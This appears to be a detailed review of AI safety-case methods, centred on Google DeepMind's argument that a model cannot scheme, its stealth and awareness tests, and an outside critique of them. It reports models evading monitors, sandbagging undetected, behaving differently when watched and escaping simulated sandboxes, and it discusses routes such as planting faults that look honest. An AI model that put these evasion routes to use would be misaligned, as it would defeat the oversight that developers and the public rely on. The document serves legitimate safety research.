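| D8.2: Extra training fails to bring out an ability | 73% |
| D2.1: Novel attacks do harm before monitoring catches them | 71% |
| D3.1: Some methods of attack stay secret | 69% |
| D5.2: Combined scores miss how skills work together | 68% |
| D2.2: Developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product | 67% |
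| D5.1: Testers pick tasks the system does badly on | 66% |
| D8.1: Others find better ways to use the system | 62% |
| D8.3: A scheming system evades the extra training | 19% |

Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. The paper treats this consistency as a strength, and an outside reviewer could repeat the procedure. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes whatever roles they play, much as the branches with a common cause of failure can fail together. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

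Apart from the one for scheming, the estimates are also too close together to show which doubt is most serious. If the eight doubts were independent and any one of them would defeat the case, the chance that none holds would be less than one in 3,000. The team did not draw that conclusion, because it expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

### Which doubt to investigate first

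Developers cannot investigate every defeater at once. Barrett's team recommends starting with those that threaten the logic of a step, and then those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes can make other work obsolete. For the rest, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a score:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

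"Probability" is the chance that the defeater holds, and "impact" is how much confidence in the top claim of the argument would rise if the team refuted the defeater. The weights $w$ reflect what matters to the developer. In the fragment, the team assumed that refuting D1, the doubt about slow detection, would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise confidence in C2.2.1 from 17% to 25%. Refuting D2 would raise it to only 20%. With equal weights, and invented figures for probability and effort, D1 scored 1.38 and D2 scored 0.85, so D1 should come first.

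The order is sensible, but the confidence calculation had little effect on it. The impacts were 0.08 and 0.03, against probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65. Without the impact term, the scores would have been 1.25 and 0.81. The paper acknowledges the imbalance and advises developers to test how much the weights affect the ranking. The score also treats the defeaters as independent, although one experiment might settle two of them.

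### What the exercise was good for

Barrett's team had hoped to use a probability to show decision-makers how far to trust the top-level claim and to help engineers decide when to stop work. The team concluded that neither use was realistic for this case, because confidence in a complete version could easily fall to zero. It agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument.

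The branch about novel attacks presented a further obstacle. If some doubt about monitoring remains and the developer wants to accept it as a residual doubt, then under Assurance 2.0 someone must assess how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. There is very little to base an estimate on, because the doubt is about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The paper suggests putting more effort into showing that society could withstand such an attack.

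Assigning the probabilities did improve the argument, because the team had to write down the claims under C2.2, state the side-warrants and ask what could make each one false. This is how it found D1 and D2, neither of which depends on the figures. The team thought the most realistic aim was for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks. For executives, it proposed a chart with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the agreement among experts and the numerical confidence, which would give a board much more to ask about than a single percentage. In the team's mock-up, numerical confidence is low, which it expected to prompt questions.

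### Estimating harm instead of confidence

A 17% confidence in C2.2.1 means that the argument gives a reader little reason to believe the claim, not that there is an 83% chance of a disastrous cyberattack. The claim might still be true, and even if it is false, a novel attack might never happen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a weather forecast, where the forecaster's record is separate from the weather being forecast. One remedy it suggests is to put the probability inside the claim, for example by claiming that the chance of misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated percentage. The argument would then have to justify that percentage.

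Clymer and colleagues do something close to this in their example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Their basic calculation compares how many attacks succeed with and without the assistant. The hardest part is estimating how much the safeguards slow people down.

The red team works through a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of what a novice would need, and the developer records how many each member has fulfilled after a given amount of time. Real users would also lose their accounts if the company caught them. Constant bans would disrupt the experiment, so the developer measures separately how long it takes to get round a ban and adds that time on. The result is an estimate of $E(r)$, the total time needed to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. If a novice would make $Q$ requests a day to an unguarded assistant, the two chances of success are related like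 this:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose that 60 requests, at two a day, would give someone a 4% chance of success after 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 45 days, that person reaches 4% only on day 75. Anyone who would give up after two months never gets that far. The developer then puts the guarded figures into the basic calculation. (The numbers here are also invented.)

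Some of these inputs are measured, which is an advantage over asking how sure someone feels about a claim. The developer can repeat the red-team exercise every month and watch the estimate of harm change. Other inputs, including the number of attempts and how long people persist, come from expert opinion. The outline of the case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence that the model's assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing the cautious option everywhere may raise false alarms.

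The team admits that some of the model's six main assumptions are false, though they think a developer can allow for this. One of the false assumptions is that attempts succeed or fail independently. If somebody published a reliable way past the safeguards, every attacker would benefit at once. The team therefore simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time.

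That depends on attacks being slow. The model counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats to future work. Astra's attack on a browser took less than two days, so a month would be far too long against misuse of that kind.

An estimate of harm also needs an argument that the estimate is right, so the question of confidence comes back. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple way to combine the two. Let $P$ be the reviewer's confidence in the argument, $R_1$ the risk if it is correct and $R_2$ the risk if it is not:

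$$R = P \times R_1 + (1 - P) \times R_2$$

In the earlier invented example, an assistant with safeguards led to one extra successful attack and one without them led to ten. If a reviewer is 80% sure that the argument for the safeguards is right, and assumes that the safeguards do nothing if it is wrong, the expected number of extra attacks is 2.8. Of that, 2 comes from the 20% chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer's limit were two extra attacks, the safeguards would pass on the model's estimate of one but fail once the reviewer included this doubt.

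The reviewer can use the formula without an exact figure for $P$. With a limit of two attacks, the assistant is acceptable only if $P$ is at least 89%. People who cannot agree on whether their confidence is 93% or 97% may well agree on whether it is at least 89%.

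## Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

The cyberattack template deals with people who misuse a model. A model might also do harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about this danger in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argue that a model without certain abilities could not do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

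### The outline that came first

Six months earlier, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had set out the arguments a developer might use. Many of the team worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and others came from AISI and several research groups. They split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{unacceptable outcome}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{will})$$

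A "scheming inability" argument is meant to show that the first factor is low because the model does not understand its situation or reason well enough to scheme. The other two, "harm inability" and "harm control", concern the last factor and apply the familiar inability and control arguments to a model that does scheme. Evidence that the model is aligned would lower the middle factor, but Balesni and colleagues use it only as support because they think the science behind it is too immature to be the main basis for a safety case.

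Google DeepMind's researchers offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning and expect any number it produces to be badly calibrated. They also warn that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions. In late 2024 they judged that leading models were on the verge of reasoning well enough to scheme, but only in ways that people could easily oversee with dedicated effort. They note that overseers have a far better chance of catching a model scheming if it can reason only in readable text.

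### Two abilities that harm would require

Google DeepMind's case concerns a model used inside the company and assumes the worst, that the model is misaligned. The team considered three ways such a model could do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people into bad decisions. It concluded that the model would need both situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment, and stealth, the ability to get round oversight. The model would need only "basic" situational awareness but "top human-level" stealth.

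Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, later reviewed the argument from outside. With their numbering and shortened wording, it looks like this:

```
Claim C1: Model X, in deployment Y, could not do severe harm
          even if misaligned.
    Claim C1.1: To do severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both top
                human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
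        Claim C1.1.1: It needs top human-level stealth.
            C1.1.1.1: AI systems resemble people in the ways that
                      matter for oversight.
            C1.1.1.2: People under default oversight cannot do
                      severe harm.
                Evidence: threat modelling and examples
            C1.1.1.3: AI systems get oversight at least as strong.
        Claim C1.1.2: It needs basic situational awareness.
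            Evidence: expert consensus
    Claim C1.2: Model X lacks at least one of the two.
        Claim C1.2.1: X lacks top human-level stealth.
            C1.2.1.1: The proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real
                      scheming takes.
            C1.2.1.2: X does worse on them than people do.
                Evidence: test results for X and for people
        Claim C1.2.2: X lacks basic situational awareness.
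            C1.2.2.1: A model that fails the proxy tasks lacks it.
            C1.2.2.2: X fails them.
                Evidence: test results for X
```

Phuong and colleagues justify the high bar for stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

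Let $H$ mean that X could do severe harm, $T$ that it has top human-level stealth and $S$ that it has basic situational awareness. The two branches are then:

$$H \Rightarrow (T \land S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lnot T \lor \lnot S$$

The second is equivalent to $\lnot(T \land S)$. If harm requires both abilities and X does not have both, $\lnot H$ follows. The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises.

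The graph actually asks for more than the conclusion needs. If harm requires stealth and X lacks it, awareness makes no difference, and the same is true the other way round:

$$\bigl[(H \Rightarrow T) \land \lnot T\bigr] \lor \bigl[(H \Rightarrow S) \land \lnot S\bigr] \;\Rightarrow\; \lnot H$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer is 80% sure that harm requires each ability and 90% sure that X lacks each, and that all four judgements are independent. Following the graph, the reviewer multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 and then by the 99% chance that X lacks at least one ability, which gives about 63%. If the reviewer instead treats stealth and awareness as two separate arguments, each is 72% likely to hold, and the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Doubt about whether harm requires awareness therefore weakens the case less than it would if the case needed both arguments, as long as the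 argument from stealth holds. Both totals are too high, though, if a single fault such as sandbagging could invalidate both sets of tests.

Google DeepMind presents its whole case as an inability argument. In the terms Balesni and colleagues use, the half about awareness is a scheming-inability argument, but the half about stealth is closer to harm control because it depends on how well people watch the model. "Top human level" is the right bar for stealth only if the company's oversight would catch anything less, since a clumsy saboteur could succeed with no oversight at all.

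### The sixteen tests

The team wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and published them so that others could run them. In the stealth tests, a model must achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion.

| Stealth test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Hiding the traces of a forbidden action |
| Classifier evasion | Getting past an automated monitor |
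| Strategic rule breaking | Judging, over a long task, which breaches of the rules will go unnoticed |
| Oversight pattern | Noticing regularities in how others check its work |
| Decision sabotage | Steering a person towards a bad decision without arousing suspicion |

Phuong and colleagues divide situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to reach a goal, and looking for new ones. In the tests, the model does an ordinary task as an agent on a computer, and the testers measure whether it notices something about its own set-up that affects the task, such as a limit on the length of its answers or a broken tool.

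The two sets of tests have different standards. For stealth, the model has to score below a human baseline, because the claim is about top human ability. For awareness, the team set a pass rate. Few people took the stealth tests, and the paper says their results "should be taken with a pinch of salt". It also describes its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". A model that failed nearly everything would stay below almost any threshold, but for a model that scored near a threshold, the choice of threshold would decide the result.

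None of the leading models tested in 2025 showed worrying levels of stealth or situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of the case, did poorly on the tests of covert action and failed most of the awareness tests. In the decision sabotage tests, however, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. These rates are not a clean measure of stealth, since a person may give way to time pressure or a persuasive argument. They are still awkward for the case, because steering decisions is one of its three routes to harm and a model that succeeds undetected a third of the time can keep trying.

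### The doubts its authors raised

Phuong and colleagues raised many objections to their own argument. Barrett and colleagues attribute ten of the defeaters on their annotated copy of the graph to the Google team:

| Claim | Defeater |
|---|---|
| C1.1.1.1 | The model has another superhuman skill, such as coding, and can do harm without triggering oversight |
| C1.1.1.1 | It acts too fast for people to oversee |
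| C1.1.1.1 | It gets more chances to do harm than a person, so it needs less stealth |
| C1.1.1.3 | Oversight of AI is weaker than oversight of people, especially if AI writes large volumes of code |
| C1.1.1.3 | Economic pressure discourages strong oversight |
| C1.2.1.1 | The stealth tests are too hard or too specific |
| C1.2.1.2 | Low scores understate the model's ability |
| C1.2.1.2 | The human baselines are few and noisy |
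| C1.2.2.1 | The awareness tests are too hard or too specific |
| C1.2.2.2 | Low scores understate the model's ability |

A model passes this kind of safety check if it fails a test of its abilities, so if the test is harder than real sabotage, a dangerous model could pass the check. Low scores could also understate a model's ability if it is sandbagging or recognises the test, or if other developers later build better supporting software around it.

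Five of the ten defeaters concern the comparison with human employees. The one about a model having more chances is particularly strong. A clumsy employee may get one or two attempts before losing the job, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Detecting the first attempt helps only if the company then shuts down or closely examines all the copies. The outside reviewers used historical examples to dispute C1.1.1.2, the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot do severe harm, but none of the ten defeaters concerns that claim.

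The Google team considered its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The team extended the conclusion to a model's immediate successors for about four months. Reusing a test result this way is reasonable if scores are far below the thresholds and rise steadily, but a sudden jump in ability would invalidate the extended conclusion.

### What Google said about later models

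Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, six months after the paper and outside that window, so Google needed new results. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the claim that severe harm requires basic awareness and top human-level stealth. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, though the report mentions five stealth tests in another place without explaining the difference. Google tested a slightly earlier version of the model, with software that prompted it to plan and reflect, and gave it 50 attempts.

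Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". A model reaches this level when it has enough awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but clearly higher on two awareness tests and much lower on the oversight-pattern test. There is no obvious reason why a newer and generally more capable model would be worse at noticing patterns. The drop could be chance, or the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability.

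Google also used the inability claim to interpret other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but they thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Their assessment therefore rested partly on sixteen tests with uncertain thresholds.

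However, Google did not formally base the release on them. In version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the misalignment levels were exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company regarded its tests of whether a model can automate AI research as the more mature approach to misalignment.

That changed in April 2026 with version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which turns the old Level 1, in almost the same words, into a "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level". Tracked levels cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels. If a model is below all the levels, Google considers the risk acceptable. Once a model reaches this one, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. It can take into account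 how the model tends to behave and how good the defences against it are, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The framework requires a full safety case only at the critical levels. It also has no successor to the old Level 2, which covered models that could undermine control even while someone monitored their outputs and reasoning.

Google now has criteria for a model that no longer counts as unable to scheme, but the criteria do not include a safety case.

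*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* measures how often Gemini models misbehave, which is a separate question from whether they could do so undetected. In simulated tasks, the models misbehaved about 2–3% of the time, and as much as 8% when an automated tester searched for misbehaviour. Gemini 3 models showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. They also sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which usually made them behave more safely, so the 2–3% figure may understate how often they would misbehave outside tests. Recognising a test is also a form of situational awareness that Google's eleven tests could miss.

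### Whether the argument still works

In December 2026 AISI published evidence about other companies' models that bears on both halves of the case. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that in recent incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, they did not.

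A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main experiments. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved much harder mathematics problems than any earlier model the institute had tested. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving certain things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. In a third experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm far more often than earlier models. Some models also behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

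That last finding makes C1.2.2 very hard to defend for the most capable models. Whether someone is watching is one of the most relevant details of a deployment, and a model that adjusts to it has at least some basic awareness. Nobody has published results for Astra or Mythos 5.2 on Google's eleven tests, but low scores would now suggest a problem with the tests.

The claim about stealth, C1.2.1, is better supported. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and one would expect a top human saboteur to be caught less often. Mythos 5.2 also refused to take part in most of the sandbox runs, and the escape rate excludes those runs. The tested version had its safeguards switched off. An experiment in which researchers tell a model to escape measures its ability to do so but gives little idea of how often it would try without being told to.

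But low stealth proves safety only if C1.1.1, the claim that harm requires top human-level stealth, is also true. The sandbox results weaken that claim, because a monitor with access only to models' actions sometimes missed models well short of that level. Google found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible, but unwritten reasoning has grown, and a readable transcript is less useful if a model can do much of its planning without writing it down. Test scores are also less trustworthy than in 2025, because OpenAI has since found that Astra can follow instructions to underperform without its monitors detecting it.

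A developer cannot credibly argue that the leading models of late 2026 are unable to scheme. It might still argue that a particular model is not stealthy enough to defeat a particular set of defences, but it would have to show that those defences work, which makes this a control argument. Under the older formula, if the chance that a model can scheme is 90% and the developer wants the overall risk of an unacceptable outcome to be below one in 10,000, the other two factors must multiply to less than about one in 9,000. Without strong evidence that the model is aligned, nearly all of that reduction in risk has to come from the defences.

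## The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's published case that a model cannot scheme was detailed enough for outsiders to examine every step. A team from Arcadia Impact's taskforce did so, and its April 2026 paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, is the fullest published check of an argument graph for a frontier model. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, had co-invented.

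### What Assurance 2.0 demands

The method's standard is "indefeasible" confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires developers to answer every credible objection so thoroughly that nobody expects an overlooked doubt to change the decision. Developers may leave doubts unresolved if they are confident those doubts would not change it. A team can stop work once it meets this standard. The standard's weakness is that a team can only judge whether an objection is credible if somebody has thought of it.

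The method limits argument steps to five kinds. A step can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, split a claim into parts, calculate a value, or bring in evidence. Bringing in evidence normally takes two steps. A "measured" claim states what the evidence is, and a "useful" claim above it states what the evidence means.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference between measured and useful claims with American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, but the count left out planes that had crashed. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engines were not coming back, so the engines needed the armour. The measured claim about bullet holes was true, but the useful claim drawn from it, that the fuselage needed armour, was false. In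 Google's case, "the model solved two of the eleven awareness tests" is a measured claim, and "the model lacks situational awareness" is a useful one.

A "theory" in Assurance 2.0 is a reusable argument that a method of assurance works under specified conditions. For example, a theory might explain when an automated analysis of a program proves that certain errors cannot occur. Once experts have checked a theory, other developers can use it, and a reviewer only has to check that its conditions hold. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. Google's case cites no theories, but the reviewers treated its claim that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness as an unstated one, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

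Kemeny and Oppenheim's formula is one of several confirmation measures, which show how strongly evidence supports a useful claim. Another comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking. For a claim $C$ and evidence $E$, it is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \lnot C)}$$

The result is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim. A related calculation shows why varied evidence helps. After a program has passed many tests, another pass is expected and adds little, while a different kind of check adds more because it could still have failed.

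The method also grades the risk from any doubt that remains. A significant risk is above the threshold for concern, and the developers have to remove or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold on its own, but a hundred together might exceed it. Minor risks are manageable if their total stays below the threshold, and negligible risks are too small to matter even when combined. A finished case may contain only manageable and negligible risks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that AI cases also need a category for doubts about events outside the developer's control.

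### The order of work

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. For some of them it was their first work on safety cases. A reader could repeat the review in eight steps:

1. Learn the method, ideally by practising on a small case that another team has already reviewed.
2. Read the case separately and write down first doubts.
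3. Establish what the top-level claim covers and which decision it supports.
4. Draw a model of the system and its surroundings.
5. Work out how the system could cause harm and how serious that would be.
6. Check the notation and logic, and attach defeaters to the claims they threaten.
7. Test the theories and weigh the evidence.
8. Build counter-cases.

The reviewers recommend that group members work alone before each discussion, so that they don't adopt the first opinion they hear. To check the logic, two of the reviewers each took one branch of the graph and then criticised the other's work.

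### What the claim covers

Google's top-level claim is that model X, in deployment Y, could not do severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers found nearly every term in this claim too vague to check. Google had not defined "severe harm" in the case. In another paper, it described such harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. Drawing on a New York law and British government guidance, the reviewers therefore defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

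"Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of the roughly 185,000 employees of Google, whose products include Search, Android and driverless cars. The claim also varies in strength. In Google's abstract, the model is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but the claim in the graph is that it could not do severe harm, with no hedge and no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be deliberate, on the grounds that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader claim is much harder to defend because it also has to cover severe harm the model does by mistake.

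The reviewers also questioned how long the claim could remain true. Situational awareness makes a model a better agent, and stealth draws on planning and an understanding of other people's minds, which are useful in ordinary products. Google was therefore working to improve many of the abilities that the case relied on models not having. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observations would make it invalid.

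It was also unclear whether Google had used the case to decide on a release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the released model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. These results contributed to the card's finding that the model had not reached either of the company's danger levels for deceptive alignment. Google ran the tests on the March version and did not repeat them for the May version. But the card doesn't set out the argument graph, and Google's framework later described its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory.

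The reviewers left open whether Google DeepMind's case was a deployment case or a research paper, and applied the standards for a deployment decision. That choice affects how much weight some of their criticisms deserve. They object, for instance, that Google published no log of hazards, no target for reducing risk and no estimate of the risk that remained. A deployment case needs all three, but a research paper proposing a new kind of argument can reasonably leave them for later. Doubts about whether the argument works apply to both kinds of document.

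### A model of the whole system

Reviewers cannot judge whether a test is relevant without knowing what system the claim is about. Google did not provide a model of the system, so the team drew one with eleven components in four layers:

```
People         the person who sets the task
               the reviewer who can approve or stop the work
Orchestration  agent software that runs the model step by step
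               assembly of prompts and background information
               memory
Inference      the language model          <- what Google tested
Control and    rules on access
execution      gateway to tools
               safety monitors
               logging
               escalation and incident response
```

Google did not test the particular combination of software, memory, access and monitoring that its employees would use. The reviewers say the tests covered only the language model, which is slightly too strong, because in the awareness tests the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer with some supporting software and tools. In their list of defeaters, they write more carefully that the stealth tests "mainly" examine the model in isolation.

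The difference matters because the other components can make up for what the model lacks. A model that cannot work out how its company monitors it may find the answer in a document added to its prompt. A system with a memory can learn a little from each task and put the pieces together later, which a test limited to one session would miss. Good monitors and narrow permissions could also make a capable model safe, and Google's tests would not show that either.

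### Routes to harm

The team next worked out how an internal model might do severe harm, to check whether every route required both abilities. It sorted the routes into two classes. In a "precursor" route, one model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model could do this deliberately, or staff could come to rely on AI for so much of their work that they no longer understand their own systems. Part of the danger is circular, because a company may use a model to help build the tests and monitors for its successors.

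In the other class, a model does the harm directly. A misaligned model might act on its own initiative, or an employee might create the danger by mistake, for example by giving an agent far more access than its task needs. The team worked through three examples of such mistakes, and in all three, stealth and situational awareness would help the model do harm but neither was necessary. If the examples are realistic, the model could do severe harm even if Google's tests were entirely accurate.

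The reviewers judged these examples moderately plausible without extra safeguards, and rated most of the deliberate routes between low and medium. They made these judgements without access to Google's internal controls. They also misstate Google's case in one passage, where they say Google thinks both abilities must be at top human level. Google requires only basic situational awareness.

The reviewers then used the routes to decide how rigorous the evidence needed to be. Car makers grade a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether anyone could control it. The reviewers judged the harm severe, exposure to hazardous situations broad and control uncertain, and concluded that the case needed the most rigorous kind of evidence.

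### Twenty defeaters

The check of the notation found missing side-warrants, undefined terms and evidence attached directly to claims. The missing side-warrants weaken the case most, because they would have stated why failing the tests means a model lacks the ability.

The team then went through each claim and step looking for defeaters. The published list has 20, of which Google had already raised ten. These are the other ten, in shortened form:

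| Claim | Defeater added by the reviewers |
|---|---|
| C1: X could not do severe harm | The claim is broader than the argument for it |
| C1.1: harm requires both abilities | A stealthy model with no awareness could do harm, because its prompt may supply the facts it needs |
| C1.1 | An aware model with no stealth could do harm, for instance by persuading staff to relax oversight |
| C1.1 | The deployment can supply part of both abilities, so the thresholds are too high |
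| C1.1.2: harm requires basic awareness | Excessive access can make awareness unnecessary |
| C1.1.2 | The cited sources do not show an expert consensus |
| C1.1.1.2: people under default oversight cannot do severe harm | Google assumes that oversight works and gives no evidence |
| C1.2.1.1: the stealth tests reflect real scheming | The tests examine the model more than the system around it |
| C1.2.2: X lacks basic awareness | The pass rate is arbitrary and may be too low |
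| C1.2.2.1: failing the tests shows a lack of awareness | The tests are narrow and cover only single sessions |

There are fewer separate problems than the total suggests. Three of the new defeaters are versions of the point that a deployment can give a model what it lacks, and two of Google's are the same doubt about elicitation applied to different branches. Google had also admitted that its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary", so the defeater about the pass rate is only partly new. Its wording also seems to get the direction of the risk backwards. A model counts as lacking awareness if it scores below the pass rate, so raising the pass rate makes the test less cautious.

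Most of the defeaters the reviewers added concern the theory behind Google's case rather than its tests. Six of their ten fall on the claim that harm requires both abilities (C1.1) or the claims beneath it, and three fall on the claim that X lacks one of them (C1.2) or the claims beneath it. Google's own ten were split evenly between C1.1 and C1.2.

### "Either ability is missing"

The reviewers listed Google's use of "or" as a fault of notation, since guidance for CAE discourages arguments in which any one of several sub-claims is enough. They recommended that Google show that X lacks both stealth and situational awareness. But the step is valid if severe harm requires both abilities. What the developer has to show therefore depends on the theory:

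| If severe harm requires | The developer must show that X lacks |
|---|---|
| both abilities | at least one |
| at least one, and either will do | both |
| neither | (tests of these abilities cannot help) |

The two defeaters behind the recommendation describe models that do harm with only one of the abilities. If such models are possible, the theory is false and the word "or" isn't the problem. Changing "or" to "and" would then save the case only if harm always requires at least one ability. The team's examples of employee mistakes require neither, so by its own analysis the recommended change is not enough.

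There is still a good reason to show that both are missing. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that harm requires both abilities and 85% sure that it requires at least one. The reviewer is also 90% sure that X lacks each ability, and all these judgements are independent. If the case relies only on the theory that harm requires both, confidence in the conclusion is:

$$0.60 \times 0.99 \approx 59\%$$

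If the case also covers the weaker theory, the reviewer can add the 25% chance that only the weaker theory is true, multiplied by the 81% chance that X lacks both abilities:

$$0.60 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.81 \approx 80\%$$

Google had tested for both abilities, so it could have made the stronger argument from the same results. (The figures are invented.)

Assurance 2.0 also allows "or" steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby find useful for refuting a claim. A safety case normally needs all its parts to hold, so showing that one part fails is enough to refute it. The reviewers rely on this in their counter-cases.

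### What accidents show about scheming

The reviewers found the support for Google's theory thin. Google labels its evidence that people under default oversight cannot do severe harm "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. For the claim that harm requires situational awareness, Google cites two works as expert consensus. Both support the claim that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but they don't establish how much, and one also discusses alignment failures that require none.

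The team then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that this could cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change passed through ordinary controls and caused damage before anyone could stop it, even though nobody at either company was hiding anything.

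The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss does not, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. The outage directly contradicts Google's claim, as worded, that people under default oversight cannot do severe harm. It also counts fully against a top-level claim that covers mistakes.

The CrowdStrike accident bears less directly on scheming. Google DeepMind could narrow its claim to say that people under ordinary oversight cannot do severe harm on purpose unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The accident does not refute that, because CrowdStrike's engineers did not have to find a fault that would do enormous damage, get it past colleagues who might suspect them, or behave normally while they waited. Thousands of companies release software every day, and a rare disaster among them does not show that a particular saboteur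 could cause one at will.

But accidents do undermine the need for *top human-level* stealth. A saboteur has to stay hidden only until the damage is done, and CrowdStrike shows that one accepted change can be enough. An attacker can also choose the most damaging fault and make it look like an honest error. Suppose that code review catches 99.9% of such faults, and that an honest-looking fault leads only to a correction. A model that introduces 2,000 of them over its working life would have an 86% chance of getting at least one through:

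$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

Most faults that got through would do little harm, and a company might notice the pattern long before the two-thousandth. Still, the calculation requires patience and a large amount of work more than exceptional stealth, and AI systems produce a large amount of work. (These figures are invented too.)

The reviewers mention a more relevant example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid unauthorised bets from the bank. Kerviel was under ordinary oversight, and his deliberate deception did severe harm by the team's definition. Google could reply that he was unusually good at evading controls. Whether that reply works depends on what "top human-level" means, which Google had not defined.

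### Weighing the test results

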